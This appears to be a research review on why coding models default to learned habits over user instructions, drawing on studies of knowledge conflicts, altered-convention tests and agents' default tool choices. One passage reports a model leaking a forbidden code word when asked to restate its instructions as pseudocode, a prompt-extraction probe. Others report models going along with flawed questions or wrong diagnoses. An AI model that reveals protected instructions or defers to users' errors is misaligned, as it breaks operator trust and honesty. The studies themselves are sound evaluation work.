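Raising an exception, a signal that something has gone wrong, prevents failures that would be hard to trace later, according to *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior* (2026). Code that catches the exception and carries on can hide the same failure. Developers can write tests that pass only if the program raises the right exception, and a model trained on many such tests should write code that hides fewer errors.

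The habit has at least two other possible explanations. Much of the code in pretraining data comes from production software, where these statements belong, and human raters may think cautious code looks more professional. Comparing one model before and after it trained on tests would help identify the cause. If test rewards cause the habit, it should appear or grow at that stage, whereas the earlier version should already have it if pretraining is the cause. Nobody seems to have published this comparison for defensive code, so the test-reward hypothesis is plausible but untested.

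### Learned knowledge and supplied text inside a model

Other researchers have looked for where in a model learned knowledge and the text of the prompt conflict. They have mostly used facts, because the two possible answers are easy to tell apart. A typical prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested such prompts on 31 models and measured the probabilities of "Warsaw" and "London" after each layer, one of the successive steps of a model's computation. The two probabilities separated clearly only in the second half of the layers.

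*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) attributed the competition to particular attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. "Memory heads" promoted the learned answer, "context heads" promoted the supplied one, and disabling either kind shifted the result. That division now looks less clear, because *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) found that the same heads can contribute to both answers. Changing a set of heads can still have a large effect, at least in models that also process images. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) tested the model LLaVA-NeXT on pictures that contradicted what it had learned. Strengthening some heads and weakening others raised the share of answers that matched its learned knowledge to 74 percent, and the reverse change lowered it to 16 percent.

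Results for code are less encouraging. In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters solve short Python problems, and noted which functions the solutions used. They then repeated the problems with a statement that Python had removed one of those functions. The models still used it in the vast majority of cases. When the statement also named a replacement, the 8-billion-parameter model often used both the old function and the new one.

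Many of these statements were false of real Python, so a model that ignored them would have written code that runs. But models also have trouble with real changes. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that models still wrote outdated calls when the prompt included the new specification.

Bae and colleagues could partly detect the conflict from the models' activations, but they found no reliable way to control which source a model followed. A simple classifier trained on factual questions reached at most 80.65 percent accuracy on code, in the largest model, and did little better than guessing in most layers. Adjusting the activations to make a model follow the other source worked in at most about 20 percent of coding cases.

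How closely a model follows its prompt also varies. In tests by Fouilhé and colleagues, changing only the wording of the question altered the rate of learned answers by as much as 95 percentage points. Larger models relied more on what they had learned. Post-training reduced that reliance by 13 points on average in the Qwen3 family but increased it by 21 in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3. A fluent passage of about 120 tokens supporting the false statement made all 31 models more likely to accept it. By analogy, a paragraph explaining an unusual convention might work better than a bare rule, though none of these experiments tested coding conventions.

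### Four failures that look alike

A programmer who gets the default cannot tell from the code alone what went wrong. The prompt may not have specified the choice, as with storage in the first version of the expense page. If it did, the failure may have come at any of the three stages described in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026). The model may have missed the instruction, recognized it but wrongly resolved a conflict with another instruction, or stated the right decision but not carried it out.

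Researchers studied conflicts between a standing instruction from whoever set up the system and a later request from a user, where the standing instruction should take priority. They sorted the failures by examining reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working towards its answer. They also placed zero, four or eight unrelated exchanges between the two instructions to test whether distance mattered.

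Failures generally increased with the distance between the conflicting instructions, but the models failed in different ways. On rules about format and wording, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mostly resolved the conflict wrongly when the instructions were close together. As the distance grew, it increasingly missed the first instruction. On rules about protected information, Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often reached the right decision but then didn't follow it. In one test, an instruction forbade revealing the code word "noragrets", and the user asked for the instructions as pseudocode. The pseudocode included the word, even though the reasoning trace included a note that it must not appear.

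A learned coding habit is not an instruction, so the taxonomy applies to vibe coding only by analogy. A trace is also an imperfect record of how a model arrived at its output. But the same distinctions lead to different predictions about what a programmer should try:

| What went wrong | What should help |
|---|---|
| The prompt left the choice open | Stating the choice once |
| The model missed the instruction | Repeating it next to the request |
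| The model resolved the conflict wrongly | Saying that the unusual choice is deliberate and takes priority |
| The model decided correctly but did not carry it out | Checking the draft and asking for a correction |

In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025), Jang, Kim and colleagues altered well-known mathematics problems and puzzles so that the familiar solution no longer applied, but models sometimes used it anyway. One prompt stated that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, a classic puzzle about moving discs between pegs. A model treated the statement as a typing error and solved the Tower of Hanoi. Extended reasoning sometimes made the results worse. Among attempts that had registered the altered conditions, Qwen3-32B got 74 percent of the puzzles right without extended reasoning and 38 percent with it, although it made almost no difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Adding a hint to follow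 the conditions as written raised Qwen's score on one set of altered mathematics problems from 33 percent to between 38 and 45 percent. These models date from early 2025, but the result suggests that telling a model a choice is deliberate only partly solves the problem.

There is better evidence for having the model check its draft. Kariyappa and Suh had models review their own answers against the instructions and rewrite any that broke them. This cut failures on rules about format and wording by 81 to 99 percent in three models, but made the typical wait 48 percent longer.

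Their results also bear on Karpathy's experience with Opus, which broke his style rules and could then list the violations. In another test, Gemma-4-31B-IT had a standing instruction to answer only in English, and the user then asked for French. It kept to English in 61.7 percent of cases after one unrelated exchange and in none after eight. When asked directly whether the request conflicted with the instruction, it answered correctly almost every time. Opus could likewise have missed the rules while writing and found them only when Karpathy's question pointed to them, rather than failing to carry out a correct decision.

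### When the default is a good guess

A strong prior often helps the user. Suppose that of every 100 people who send the same vague request, 95 want the common solution and five want one particular alternative. A model that always returns the common solution satisfies 95 percent of them. A model that returns the common solution 95 percent of the time and the alternative 5 percent of the time satisfies only 90.5 percent (0.95² + 0.05²). Narrow output is a fault in a story generator, but it may be the best policy for somebody who wants one working expense page and has no preference about storage.

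A model also should not treat everything in its prompt as true. Users make mistakes, and Jang and colleagues accept that it is not inherently wrong for a model to suspect one. Fouilhé and colleagues note that a model should resist false information planted in its input. A programmer would probably prefer the model to question a context file that names a nonexistent function.

How far this excuses the substitution depends on how often an unusual instruction is a mistake. If one in a hundred is, a model that silently substitutes the usual form will be wrong 99 times out of 100, and asking the user would take little time. The surrounding code is also evidence of what the user wants. Nanochat already had a working gradient routine, so its author was much less likely to want DDP than a random PyTorch user.

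A pattern's frequency in training data is also a poor measure of how many people want it now. Deprecated functions are common because programmers wrote a great deal of code before the replacements existed. A model may call one because it predicts old code well, even when the user wants the replacement.

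## Experiments in which the instruction contradicts a habit

Researchers can measure how strong a habit is by giving a model a task it normally does well and changing one convention. A model that adds correctly in base ten but not in base nine evidently knows how to add, so its mistakes probably come from the habit of working in base ten. Ideally, the altered task is less familiar than the original but otherwise no harder, which is difficult to arrange. Researchers also need to check that the model has understood the new convention, for instance by asking a simple question that depends on it. On the odds account in the previous section, scores should fall even when the instruction is clear, because the instruction still has to outweigh what the model would otherwise have written.

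### Two tests from 2023

Python has built-in functions such as `len`, which returns the length of something, and `print`, which displays it. The language also lets a programmer swap their names. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, built a test on this. Their simplest example begins:

```python
len, print = print, len

def print_len(x):
    "Print the length of x"
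```

After the first line, `len` displays things and `print` measures them, so the function should end with `len(print(x))` instead of the usual `print(len(x))`. The researchers made 1,000 cases like this from functions on GitHub. For each one, they compared the probabilities a model gave to the original code, which ignored the swap, and to a corrected version.

Every model tested this way preferred the wrong version every time. In two families, Meta's OPT and OpenAI's GPT-3, the larger models preferred it more strongly. Larger models are generally better at predicting ordinary Python, so they may have learned the usual order more firmly. However, size made little difference in CodeGen, a family trained on code.

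The researchers could not get probabilities from the chat models of the time, so they showed each model both versions and asked which was correct. Guessing would have scored 50 percent. Two early Claude models scored between 10 and 18 percent, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored below 4 percent.

In the same year, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, described an imaginary language called ThonPy. It is the same as Python except that it numbers the items in a list from one, whereas Python numbers them from zero. Take a list called `days` that holds Mon, Tue and Wed:

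| Expression | Result in Python | Result in ThonPy |
|---|---|---|
| `days[1]` | Tue | Mon |
| `days[3]` | an error | Wed |
| `days[len(days) - 1]` | Wed | Tue |

The last row shows a common way to get the final item. The length is 3, so the expression selects index 2, which is the last item in Python but the middle one in ThonPy. If a model wrote this out of habit, the program would run but return the wrong day. Counting from one is not unusual, since R and MATLAB also do it.

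Wu and colleagues altered 11 tasks. Besides ThonPy, the altered versions included arithmetic in base nine and chess with the knights and bishops swapped. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2, and used easy questions to check whether the models had understood each change. The models beat chance on most of the altered tasks, so they could apply a new rule to some extent, but they did consistently and substantially worse than on the ordinary versions.

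### Requests that go against training conventions

Some habits come from post-training, because most of its example answers are correct, tidy and conventional. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, September 2025) presents 1,012 questions of eight kinds, half in English and half in Chinese, that call for something those example answers rarely contain. A language model graded the answers, and in a validation test its grades matched those of human experts 98 percent of the time. The table gives English scores, in percent, for three of the models, one of them with and without extended reasoning.

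| What the question calls for | o3, high reasoning | Claude Opus 4, reasoning | Qwen3-235B, reasoning | Qwen3-235B, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing out a flaw in the question | 57 | 30 | 6 | 35 |
| Deliberate mistakes in the text | 88 | 84 | 57 | 36 |
| Code without comments | 83 | 80 | 80 | 85 |
| Unconventional formatting | 68 | 47 | 58 | 22 |
| Wrong answers on purpose | 79 | 90 | 58 | 22 |
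| Avoiding the stock solution to a familiar kind of problem | 71 | 62 | 40 | 47 |
| Following instructions that change partway | 85 | 61 | 65 | 59 |
| Answering from a counterfactual premise | 82 | 85 | 69 | 52 |
| Overall | 76 | 67 | 54 | 40 |

The o3 model had the highest overall score in English, ahead of GPT-5 at 74 percent, but failed about a quarter of the questions. The models did fairly well on code without comments, the kind of question closest to vibe coding, though the best English score was only 86 percent. A failure there doesn't necessarily mean that the model added a comment, because a question could have other requirements. One example also required every variable name to be a single letter followed by a number, and allowed no text outside the code.

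*Inverse IFEval* has no ordinary version of each question, so it can't separate habit from difficulty. For example, one task is to answer ten easy questions and get exactly five wrong, which requires keeping count even if a model has no habit of answering correctly. The best evidence for habit is a change in ranking. Qwen3-235B without extended reasoning ranked fifth on IFEval, an older test of ordinary instructions, but fifteenth on *Inverse IFEval*.

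Extended reasoning raised Qwen3-235B's score on tasks that asked for deliberately wrong answers from 22 to 58 percent. But it lowered the score on flawed questions from 35 to 6 percent, and from 45 to 17 percent in Chinese. In one flawed question, two workshops assemble 36 and 40 televisions a day, and the user asks how many they assemble in total in 20 days. The right answer is 1,520, but the four options run from 1,516 to 1,519. A good reply would point out that no option is correct instead of picking one.

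Jang and colleagues, whose altered mathematics problems and puzzles the previous section described, did compare scores on the altered mathematics problems with scores on the originals. Their set, ReasoningTrap, was published in May 2025 and has 84 mathematics problems and 80 puzzles. To write the mathematics problems, they had a model propose five unusual variants of each original, then discarded the more than nine in ten that were contradictory, had no solution or had the same answer as the original.

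Qwen3-32B solved 75 percent of the original problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and 33 percent of the altered ones. Both figures count only attempts in which the model had registered the conditions. Jang and colleagues sorted the failures into three modes:

- In interpretation overload, the model considers several readings of a plain condition and drifts between them. In one puzzle a pair of rabbits is "permanently infertile", so the population never grows. A model decided that this meant temporarily infertile, and returned to the familiar puzzle in which rabbits multiply.
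- In input distrust, the model treats the unusual condition as a typing or translation error.
- In partial instruction attention, the model uses only some of the conditions, usually the later or more prominent ones.

Longer reasoning usually made these failures more common. On the altered puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 80 percent without extended reasoning and 66 percent with it, again counting only attempts in which it had registered the conditions. Cutting off Qwen3-32B's reasoning after 2,000 tokens raised its score on the altered AIME problems from 33 to 54 percent, but lowered its score on the originals, which needed the longer reasoning, from 75 to 31 percent.

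Reasoning may therefore help or hurt, depending on whether the habit concerns the form of the answer or the method of solution. If the user wants an essay without paragraphs, a model can plan the essay as usual and then check its draft against the request. If the habit is a method of solution, the model can return to it at each further step. Jang and colleagues compared each paragraph of a model's reasoning with the habitual solution and with the one the instructions required. Accuracy held up until about 40 percent of the paragraphs were closer to the habitual solution, and then fell sharply.

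The results from *Inverse IFEval* only partly fit this explanation. Its questions about familiar kinds of problem are the closest equivalent, and on these, reasoning lowered Qwen3-235B's score from 47 to 40 percent in English but raised it from 58 to 63 percent in Chinese. Reasoning helped a great deal in both languages when the task was to give deliberately wrong answers, which only requires the model to change the form of what it already knows.

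### Familiar symbols with new meanings

A model might fail an altered task because the task is unfamiliar or because an old meaning interferes. Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*. They gave models the complete formal rules of a small language resembling C, followed by a program. The model had to predict whether the program would run to the end or stop with an error, and to name any rule it broke. The test used 491 working programs and five broken versions of each, such as one that divided by zero and one that used a variable that did not exist.

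The researchers then changed the language in two ways. In one version, familiar symbols swapped meanings, so that `+` meant subtraction and `*` meant division. In the other, unfamiliar symbols replaced the usual ones, so that a star might mean addition. Both versions are strange, but only the first requires the model to disregard a symbol's usual meaning.

These are the scores, in percent, of the three strongest models on short programs written by people, with the rules in one of the two notations the researchers used:

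| Model | Ordinary symbols | Exchanged meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 99 | 77 | 98 |
| Ministral 3 14B, with written reasoning | 99 | 79 | 91 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, with written reasoning | 99 | 81 | 72 |

The first two models did worse when meanings were exchanged than when new symbols were introduced, which suggests interference. But across all the models, the median loss was 19 points for exchanged meanings and 32 for new symbols. Weaker models evidently needed the familiar symbols to make sense of the program at all.

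The scores for exchanged meanings also overstate how well the models followed the new rules. Of the five planted errors, only division by zero looks different after the exchange, because it is now written with a multiplication sign. A model that ignored the new rules could therefore still be right about roughly five programs in six (83 percent). The three strongest models scored between 71 and 81 percent in both notations. They may have applied the new rules in some programs and made other mistakes, but these totals are not evidence that they did. Marinov and colleagues also found that models became worse at spotting division by zero, as we would expect if they kept reading the symbols in the usual way.

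The puzzle game Baba Is You allows a similar test with words. Its rules are blocks of text on the board, such as WALL IS STOP, and the player can change the rules by pushing the blocks around. If the blocks spell WALL IS YOU, the player controls the wall. For *Code over Words*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) built 45 levels whose rules matched the usual meanings of the words and 45 whose rules contradicted them.

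When Gemini 3 Pro Preview chose its moves directly, it solved 62 percent of the ordinary levels and 13 percent of the contradictory ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 58 to 13 percent. People who had watched a tutorial fell from 96 to 82 percent. The contradictory levels were therefore probably somewhat harder for anyone, but this explains only a small part of the models' decline.

The models did better when they wrote a program to solve the level. Gemini then solved 71 percent of the ordinary levels and 31 percent of the contradictory ones. Both scores rose, and the gap between them narrowed from 49 points to 40. Training reduced the gap further. Xu and colleagues trained a small model on about 600 pairs of examples that showed the same board under opposite rules. The model wrote code describing how the rules worked, and an ordinary search program chose the moves. It solved 93 percent of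 the ordinary levels and 76 percent of the contradictory ones, compared with 89 and 60 percent after standard training. The paired examples helped most where the board alone did not show the right answer, which suggests that developers can weaken a habit by training against it directly.

Xu and colleagues also argue that larger models have stronger habits, as Miceli-Barone and colleagues had found in 2023. They base this on a separate test comparing the probabilities that models assigned to the habitual move and to the move that followed the written rule. Llama-3-70B favoured the habitual move more strongly than Llama-3-8B did. In actual play, however, larger models sometimes did better than smaller ones. With written reasoning, Qwen2.5-72B solved 20 percent of the contradictory levels and Qwen2.5-7B solved 7 percent.

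### Earlier replies that override a new request

A habit can also form within a single conversation. The programmer with the currency app, described earlier, blamed old code for a repeated mistake, but nobody reran the request without that code to check. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison using logged conversations between people and chatbots in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*.

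In one conversation, a user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for reducing data to a few dimensions, and later asked for t-SNE, another method for the same job. The model wrote t-SNE code but kept a distance setting from the UMAP version, which caused a bug. It wrote the t-SNE code correctly when the earlier reply was removed.

Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 produce 729 replies in 150 conversations, and a second model flagged 104 of them (14 percent) for harmful carry-over from earlier answers. In 39 of the flagged replies, GPT-5.2 had followed the content or style of an earlier answer over the new request, and in 30 it had wrongly reused code. The earlier answers came from the logs and not from GPT-5.2, so a model can be influenced by code it didn't write.

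The researchers then replaced the earlier replies with irrelevant text of the same length and generated the flagged replies again. All 96 flagged problems in the three most common categories disappeared, so length alone probably did not cause them. But the replacement text contained nothing relevant to carry over, so the count was almost certain to fall to zero. Generating the replies again with the original history would have shown how many problems appear or disappear by chance.

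When Huang and colleagues replaced each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary, a grading model often rated the new answers at least as good as those based on the full history. Starting a new session might therefore help when a model keeps returning to a rejected idea. It would help less if an agent had already written the idea into the project's files, where it would read it again.

### Has the gap closed?

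These experiments do not show whether the gap has closed in the models people were using at the end of 2026. None of the experiments included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. The newest models tested were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The study of exchanged symbols appeared in autumn 2026 but used only fairly small models. The scores don't form a trend, because each test measures something different. The 2023 result, in which every model was wrong every time, is weak evidence about current models.

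Agents can also run their code, an advantage that most of these tests ruled out. In the 2023 example, the habitual `print(len(x))` would fail the first time an agent ran it. The inner call would display `x` and return `None`, and Python would then raise an error because `None` has no length. The agent could use the error to correct the code. Running the ThonPy expression `days[len(days) - 1]` would raise no error, since it returns a real day, so the agent would need a test that specified which day to expect.

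An agent may also be able to work around a new convention without adopting it. According to *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026), agents handle unfamiliar languages through metaprogramming, which means writing programs that produce or transform other programs. If the names are swapped, an agent could write the function as usual and then run a short script to exchange `len` and `print`. The final code would follow the new convention even though the model still had its old habit.

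### Models that obey a wrong diagnosis

In the experiments described so far, models did too little of what they were asked. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues, July 2026) reports that models can also do too much of it. The researchers gave five models 538 short Python programs, each with a bug and a set of tests. Every model tried to repair each program three times: once with a correct diagnosis of the bug, once with a wrong one and once with none. The wrong diagnosis was a confident claim that the bug was in another part of the program, with instructions for what to change there.

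One program called a method named `to_back`, which its author had mistakenly defined as `to_backt`. A model was told, wrongly, that the bug was in the arithmetic of a different method. It changed the arithmetic and left the misspelling, and 93 of the 99 tests ended in errors.

Jaiswal and colleagues later showed each model the same program and the wrong diagnosis, and asked whether the diagnosis identified the real cause. The models overwhelmingly answered that it did not. The researchers conclude that models know an instruction is wrong and follow it anyway, which they call "blind obedience".

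Their detailed results support a weaker conclusion. The last column of this table covers only the programs a model repaired after a correct diagnosis, and shows the share of them it failed to repair after a wrong one.

| Model | Repaired after a correct diagnosis | Repaired after a wrong diagnosis | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 96% | 85% | 13% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 90% | 66% | 30% |
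| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 60% | 36% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 74% | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5 | 87% | 56% | 40% |

The researchers designed the wrong diagnoses to leave the real bug in place, so a model that always followed them should have repaired almost none of the programs. All five models repaired more than half, so they must often have found the real bug despite the diagnosis, unless some of the wrong diagnoses were accidentally useful. But the models did not ignore the diagnoses altogether, because the two success rates were far apart.

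Even the last column probably overstates how much the models obey. A model given a wrong diagnosis may fail because it followed the bad advice, or because it lacked the correct diagnosis it had in the other attempt. The attempts with no diagnosis help separate these causes. The three models with openly available weights (Qwen3-Coder, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5) did worse with a wrong diagnosis than with none, so the bad advice itself caused some of their failures.

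The evidence that the models recognized the wrong diagnoses is also incomplete. Jaiswal and colleagues asked them to judge only wrong diagnoses, so a model that called every diagnosis wrong would have scored perfectly. A fair test would have included correct diagnoses too. The models also made these judgments in a separate request, after the repair. Four of them ran without extended reasoning and GPT-5.3 Codex with a little, so most had no opportunity to write out an assessment before they wrote the code. GPT-5.3 Codex was also the least misled, though that may be because it is better at programming.

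In another experiment, models received a failing test and a new wrong diagnosis in each of up to five rounds. Most of the programs stayed broken, and most were still broken after five more rounds without advice. However, the researchers had selected programs that the first wrong diagnosis had already made worse, so the models were unusually easy to mislead in these cases. They also limited each reply to 5,000 tokens and counted a reply that ran out of space as a failure. This limit also weakens their finding that more reasoning does not help, because at higher reasoning settings most models used all their tokens before writing any code.

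### Reconciling resistance with obedience

The two sets of results conflict less than their descriptions suggest. Models followed the request to write code without comments in 62 to 86 percent of the English cases in *Inverse IFEval*, and a wrong diagnosis made them fail on 13 to 40 percent of the programs they could otherwise repair. In both cases the instruction influenced the output but did not determine it. Researchers will notice different failures depending on whether they want the model to follow the instruction or use its own judgment.

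But this doesn't explain why some instructions have more influence than others. Models may follow an instruction when it leads to output that would be probable anyway, whether or not the instruction is correct. When a user reports the cause of a bug, the usual next step is to change the code there. Obeying a wrong diagnosis would then also be a habit, and post-training may strengthen it by rewarding models for following instructions.

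If so, familiarity should predict what models do better than correctness does. The experiments cover all four combinations:

| | The instruction leads to familiar output | The instruction leads to unusual output |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction is correct | Models usually repair the program after a correct diagnosis | Models often apply the old meaning of an exchanged symbol |
| The instruction is wrong | Models often change the wrong part of the program | Small models usually go on using a function after a false notice of its removal |

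The last case comes from the experiment by Bae and colleagues in the previous section, where many of the notices were false for real Python. Familiarity fits all four cases better than obedience or the correctness of the instructions. Models that simply obeyed would have stopped using the functions, and models that followed only correct instructions would have accepted the exchanged symbols and rejected the wrong diagnoses.

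The flawed questions in *Inverse IFEval* also fit this pattern. The familiar response to a multiple-choice question is to pick one of the four options, and the models were generally bad at doing anything else. Claude Opus 4 gave wrong answers 90 percent of the time when asked to, but it noticed a flawed question only 30 percent of the time, so it also tended to go along with the user's mistakes.

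This is only a rough test, because the four cases involve different models and tasks. The wrong diagnoses in Jaiswal and colleagues' experiment are also much more specific than the other instructions, since they name a place in the code and a change to make there. Perhaps models follow precise instructions more often than general rules. A better experiment would use one set of programs and vary the correctness of the diagnosis separately from the familiarity of the repair, so that some correct diagnoses call for a strange-looking repair and some wrong ones for an ordinary one. If familiarity matters more than correctness, models should follow the ordinary wrong advice more often than the strange correct advice.

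These results can help a vibe coder decide what to type when a program fails. A correct diagnosis helped all five models, and a wrong one was worse than none for at least three. Kimi K2.5 repaired 90 percent of the programs with a correct diagnosis and 66 percent with a wrong one. If it repaired 78 percent with none (an invented figure), a user's diagnosis would help on average only if the user was right more than half the time. A user who has not read the code may well be right less often. Pasting in the error message without comment, as Karpathy originally did, at least avoids misdirecting the model.

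## What models choose when the user leaves the choice open

Researchers audit a model's default choices, such as how it stores the data for an expense page, by sending it many requests that name no tool and recording what it builds. They repeat each request because the output varies. The percentage of responses that use each tool is an estimate of the model's prior for that tool, and a strong enough prior can outweigh an instruction.

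### Libraries and languages

*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, first posted in March 2025) tested eight models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model was given 525 short Python tasks, three times each. No task description named a library used in its reference solution. NumPy, a library for numerical work, appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution did not use it.

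The prompt required the models to import an outside library, but their preferences were similar when the researchers varied how strict this requirement was. Each model used 32 to 39 different libraries, while the reference solutions to the same tasks used 34. That makes the count weak evidence of a lack of diversity, although the researchers interpreted it that way because thousands of Python libraries are popular.

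The audit of whole projects is more relevant to vibe coding. Twist and colleagues asked each model 100 times to "write the initial code" for each of several projects. For a database project, all eight models used the SQLAlchemy library at least 99 percent of the time. The researchers also chose five projects for which Python is a poor fit, including a trading platform that has to respond very quickly. Python programs usually run much more slowly than those in languages such as C++ or Rust. Python was still the most used language in 58 percent of cases, and the models never used Rust.

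When Twist and colleagues asked the models to rank the best languages and libraries for the same projects, the rankings poorly predicted what the models used in their code. Someone who can't judge the options could therefore ask for a recommendation first and then name the recommended tool in the coding request, although the study did not test this.

### What coding agents install

An agent installs the tool it picks and builds the project around it, so the choice is harder to undo than a suggestion in a chat. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) audited Anthropic's agent for Amplifying in February 2026. They write partly for companies that sell software tools, and call knowledge of what agents choose "competitive intelligence", so striking results would appeal to their readers.

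The researchers set up four new projects: a web application built with the JavaScript framework Next.js, a data service in Python, an invoicing page that runs in the browser, and a command-line tool. Their prompts covered 20 categories of tool in five wordings each, such as "i need a database, what should i use". Not every category suited every project, so 270 combinations of project and prompt remained. Three models (Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6) answered each three times, giving 2,430 replies. The researchers restored the project's files after every prompt. Claude Code then identified a main choice in 2,073 of the replies.

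| What the prompt asked for | Most common choice | Share of identified choices |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic testing and release | GitHub Actions | 94% |
| Payments | Stripe | 91% |
| Buttons, menus and other page components | shadcn/ui | 90% |
| Feature flags (switches that turn features on or off) | Custom code | 69% |
| A database | PostgreSQL | 58% |
| User sign-in | Custom code | 48% |
| Live updates | Custom code | 21% |

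"Custom code" means Claude Code wrote the feature itself instead of installing a product. It did this 252 times across 12 of the 20 categories, although custom code was the most common choice only in the three categories shown in the table. Ong and Vikati checked 50 of these cases by hand and judged about 80 percent of them genuine. At that rate, about 200 of the 252 would be genuine. That is still more than the 152 times Claude Code chose GitHub Actions, the most frequently chosen product, though GitHub Actions could be chosen in only one category.

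The percentages also leave out replies with no clear choice. Claude Code wrote its own feature flags in 55 of the 80 replies with a clear choice, or 69 percent, but that was 41 percent of all 135 replies about feature flags. Across the whole audit, at least 136 replies, or about 6 percent, asked the user a question instead of choosing.

Claude Code's choices depended heavily on the project. For sign-in, it wrote its own code every time in the Python project, but used the ready-made library NextAuth.js 91 percent of the time in the Next.js project. Custom sign-in code deserves particular care because a mistake can expose users' accounts. For hosting, Claude Code chose Vercel all 86 times for the web projects, and Railway 82 percent of the time for the Python project.

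Defaults do not simply follow popularity. Redux, a long-established library for keeping track of a web page's data, was never the main choice in 88 replies, although Claude Code mentioned it 23 times. The default can also change when the user switches models. To connect the Next.js project to its database, Sonnet 4.5 chose the Prisma library 79 percent of the time, while Opus 4.6 always chose Drizzle, which is newer. Ong and Vikati suggest that newer training data explains the difference, which is plausible. But each percentage comes from at most 15 replies, and Sonnet and Opus are separate lines of models that may differ for other reasons.

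Some variation was due to chance. When Claude Code received the same prompt three times, it made the same choice every time in 73 percent of cases.

In March 2026, Amplifying's *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* compared Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, with OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3, across five projects and 12 categories. The agents' most common choice was the same in seven categories, and in six of those it was custom code.

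Some of the largest differences involved products that the agents' makers had bought. Anthropic acquired Bun, a program for running JavaScript, in December 2025. Claude Code chose it in 63 percent of the relevant replies, compared with 13 percent for Codex. Codex chose Statsig, a feature-flag service that OpenAI had acquired, in 27 percent of replies. Claude Code mentioned Statsig in 28 percent but never made it the main choice. Amplifying notes that these are only correlations and that differences in training data or documentation could produce the same pattern. The Bun figures also come from only 30 replies per agent. Repeating the audit with models released before the acquisitions would help, because the acquisitions can't have caused a preference that already existed.

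### Changing the default look of a web page

An audit measures a model's default, but not how easily an instruction changes it. Claude Code chose Vercel for every web project, yet it might switch to Netlify whenever a user asks. For web page design, Anthropic has described both its models' defaults and what happens when users object to them.

In *Prompting for frontend aesthetics*, a guide Anthropic published in October 2025, Rajasekaran (2025) wrote that Claude often produced simple pages with white and purple backgrounds. He supplied a block of instructions for users to paste into a context file. In it, he told the model to avoid overused fonts such as Inter and clichés such as purple gradients on white, and warned it that it still tended to settle on certain alternatives, such as the font Space Grotesk. In another block, which dealt only with fonts, he recommended Space Grotesk.

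By 2026 a different look had become common. Kyle Chayka described it in the New Yorker as beige and cream backgrounds, rust-coloured accents and large serif type, often in italics (quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Claude Aesthetic*). Serifs are the small strokes at the ends of letters, which Inter lacks. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* describes nearly the same features in that model's default style. According to the guide, they suit a restaurant or a portfolio but are a poor fit for dashboards, healthcare or financial software.

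Anthropic warns that instructions such as "don't use cream" tend to move the model to another fixed set of colours instead of producing variety. This could happen if banning cream leaves the relative odds of the other colours unchanged. In an invented example, a model uses cream for 90 percent of pages, near-black for 8 percent, and other backgrounds for the remaining 2 percent. With cream banned, it would use near-black for 8/10, or 80 percent, of pages.

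The guide recommends two remedies. One is to describe a concrete alternative, and the guide's example specifies five colour codes, the lettering style and how rounded the corners should be. The other is to have the model propose four different designs for the user to choose from before it builds anything, which is easier for people who don't know what to ask for. Anthropic says that both work reliably, but gives no success rates. Its general guide, *Prompting best practices*, similarly advises users to say what they want instead of what they don't want. In the invented example, asking for pale grey would make that background more likely, whereas banning cream would still leave it much less likely than black.

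Anthropic has also tried to correct the defaults with a plugin, *Frontend Design*, which users have installed more than 1.1 million times. The plugin's page promises to avoid generic fonts and "predictable purple gradients". A 2026 copy of its instructions on mcpservers.org lists three looks that AI-generated pages have in common. Two of them are cream with serif type and a terracotta accent, and near-black with one bright accent. A later copy, Tessl's *frontend design*, adds that the terracotta is often close to a colour that Anthropic uses for Claude.

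The earlier advice may have contributed to the new look. Rajasekaran's list of recommended fonts included Playfair Display and Fraunces, and Anthropic names both in its description of the Opus 4.8 default. If people published many pages made with his instructions, later models could have learned from those pages. Nobody has shown that this happened, and designers already used both fonts widely.

It is unclear whether the newest models have the same habit. As of December 2026, Anthropic's general guide lists design defaults among the topics for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, but not for Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2. The style may have faded, or Anthropic may have had nothing new to add.

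According to the general guide, Opus 4.5 and 4.6 also tended to add extra files, unnecessary abstractions and flexibility that nobody had requested. The suggested remedy includes telling the model not to handle errors that cannot occur. Karpathy had made much the same complaint when discussing nanochat. Anthropic's guide at least partly confirms it, but doesn't report how often the problem arises.

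### When every answer agrees

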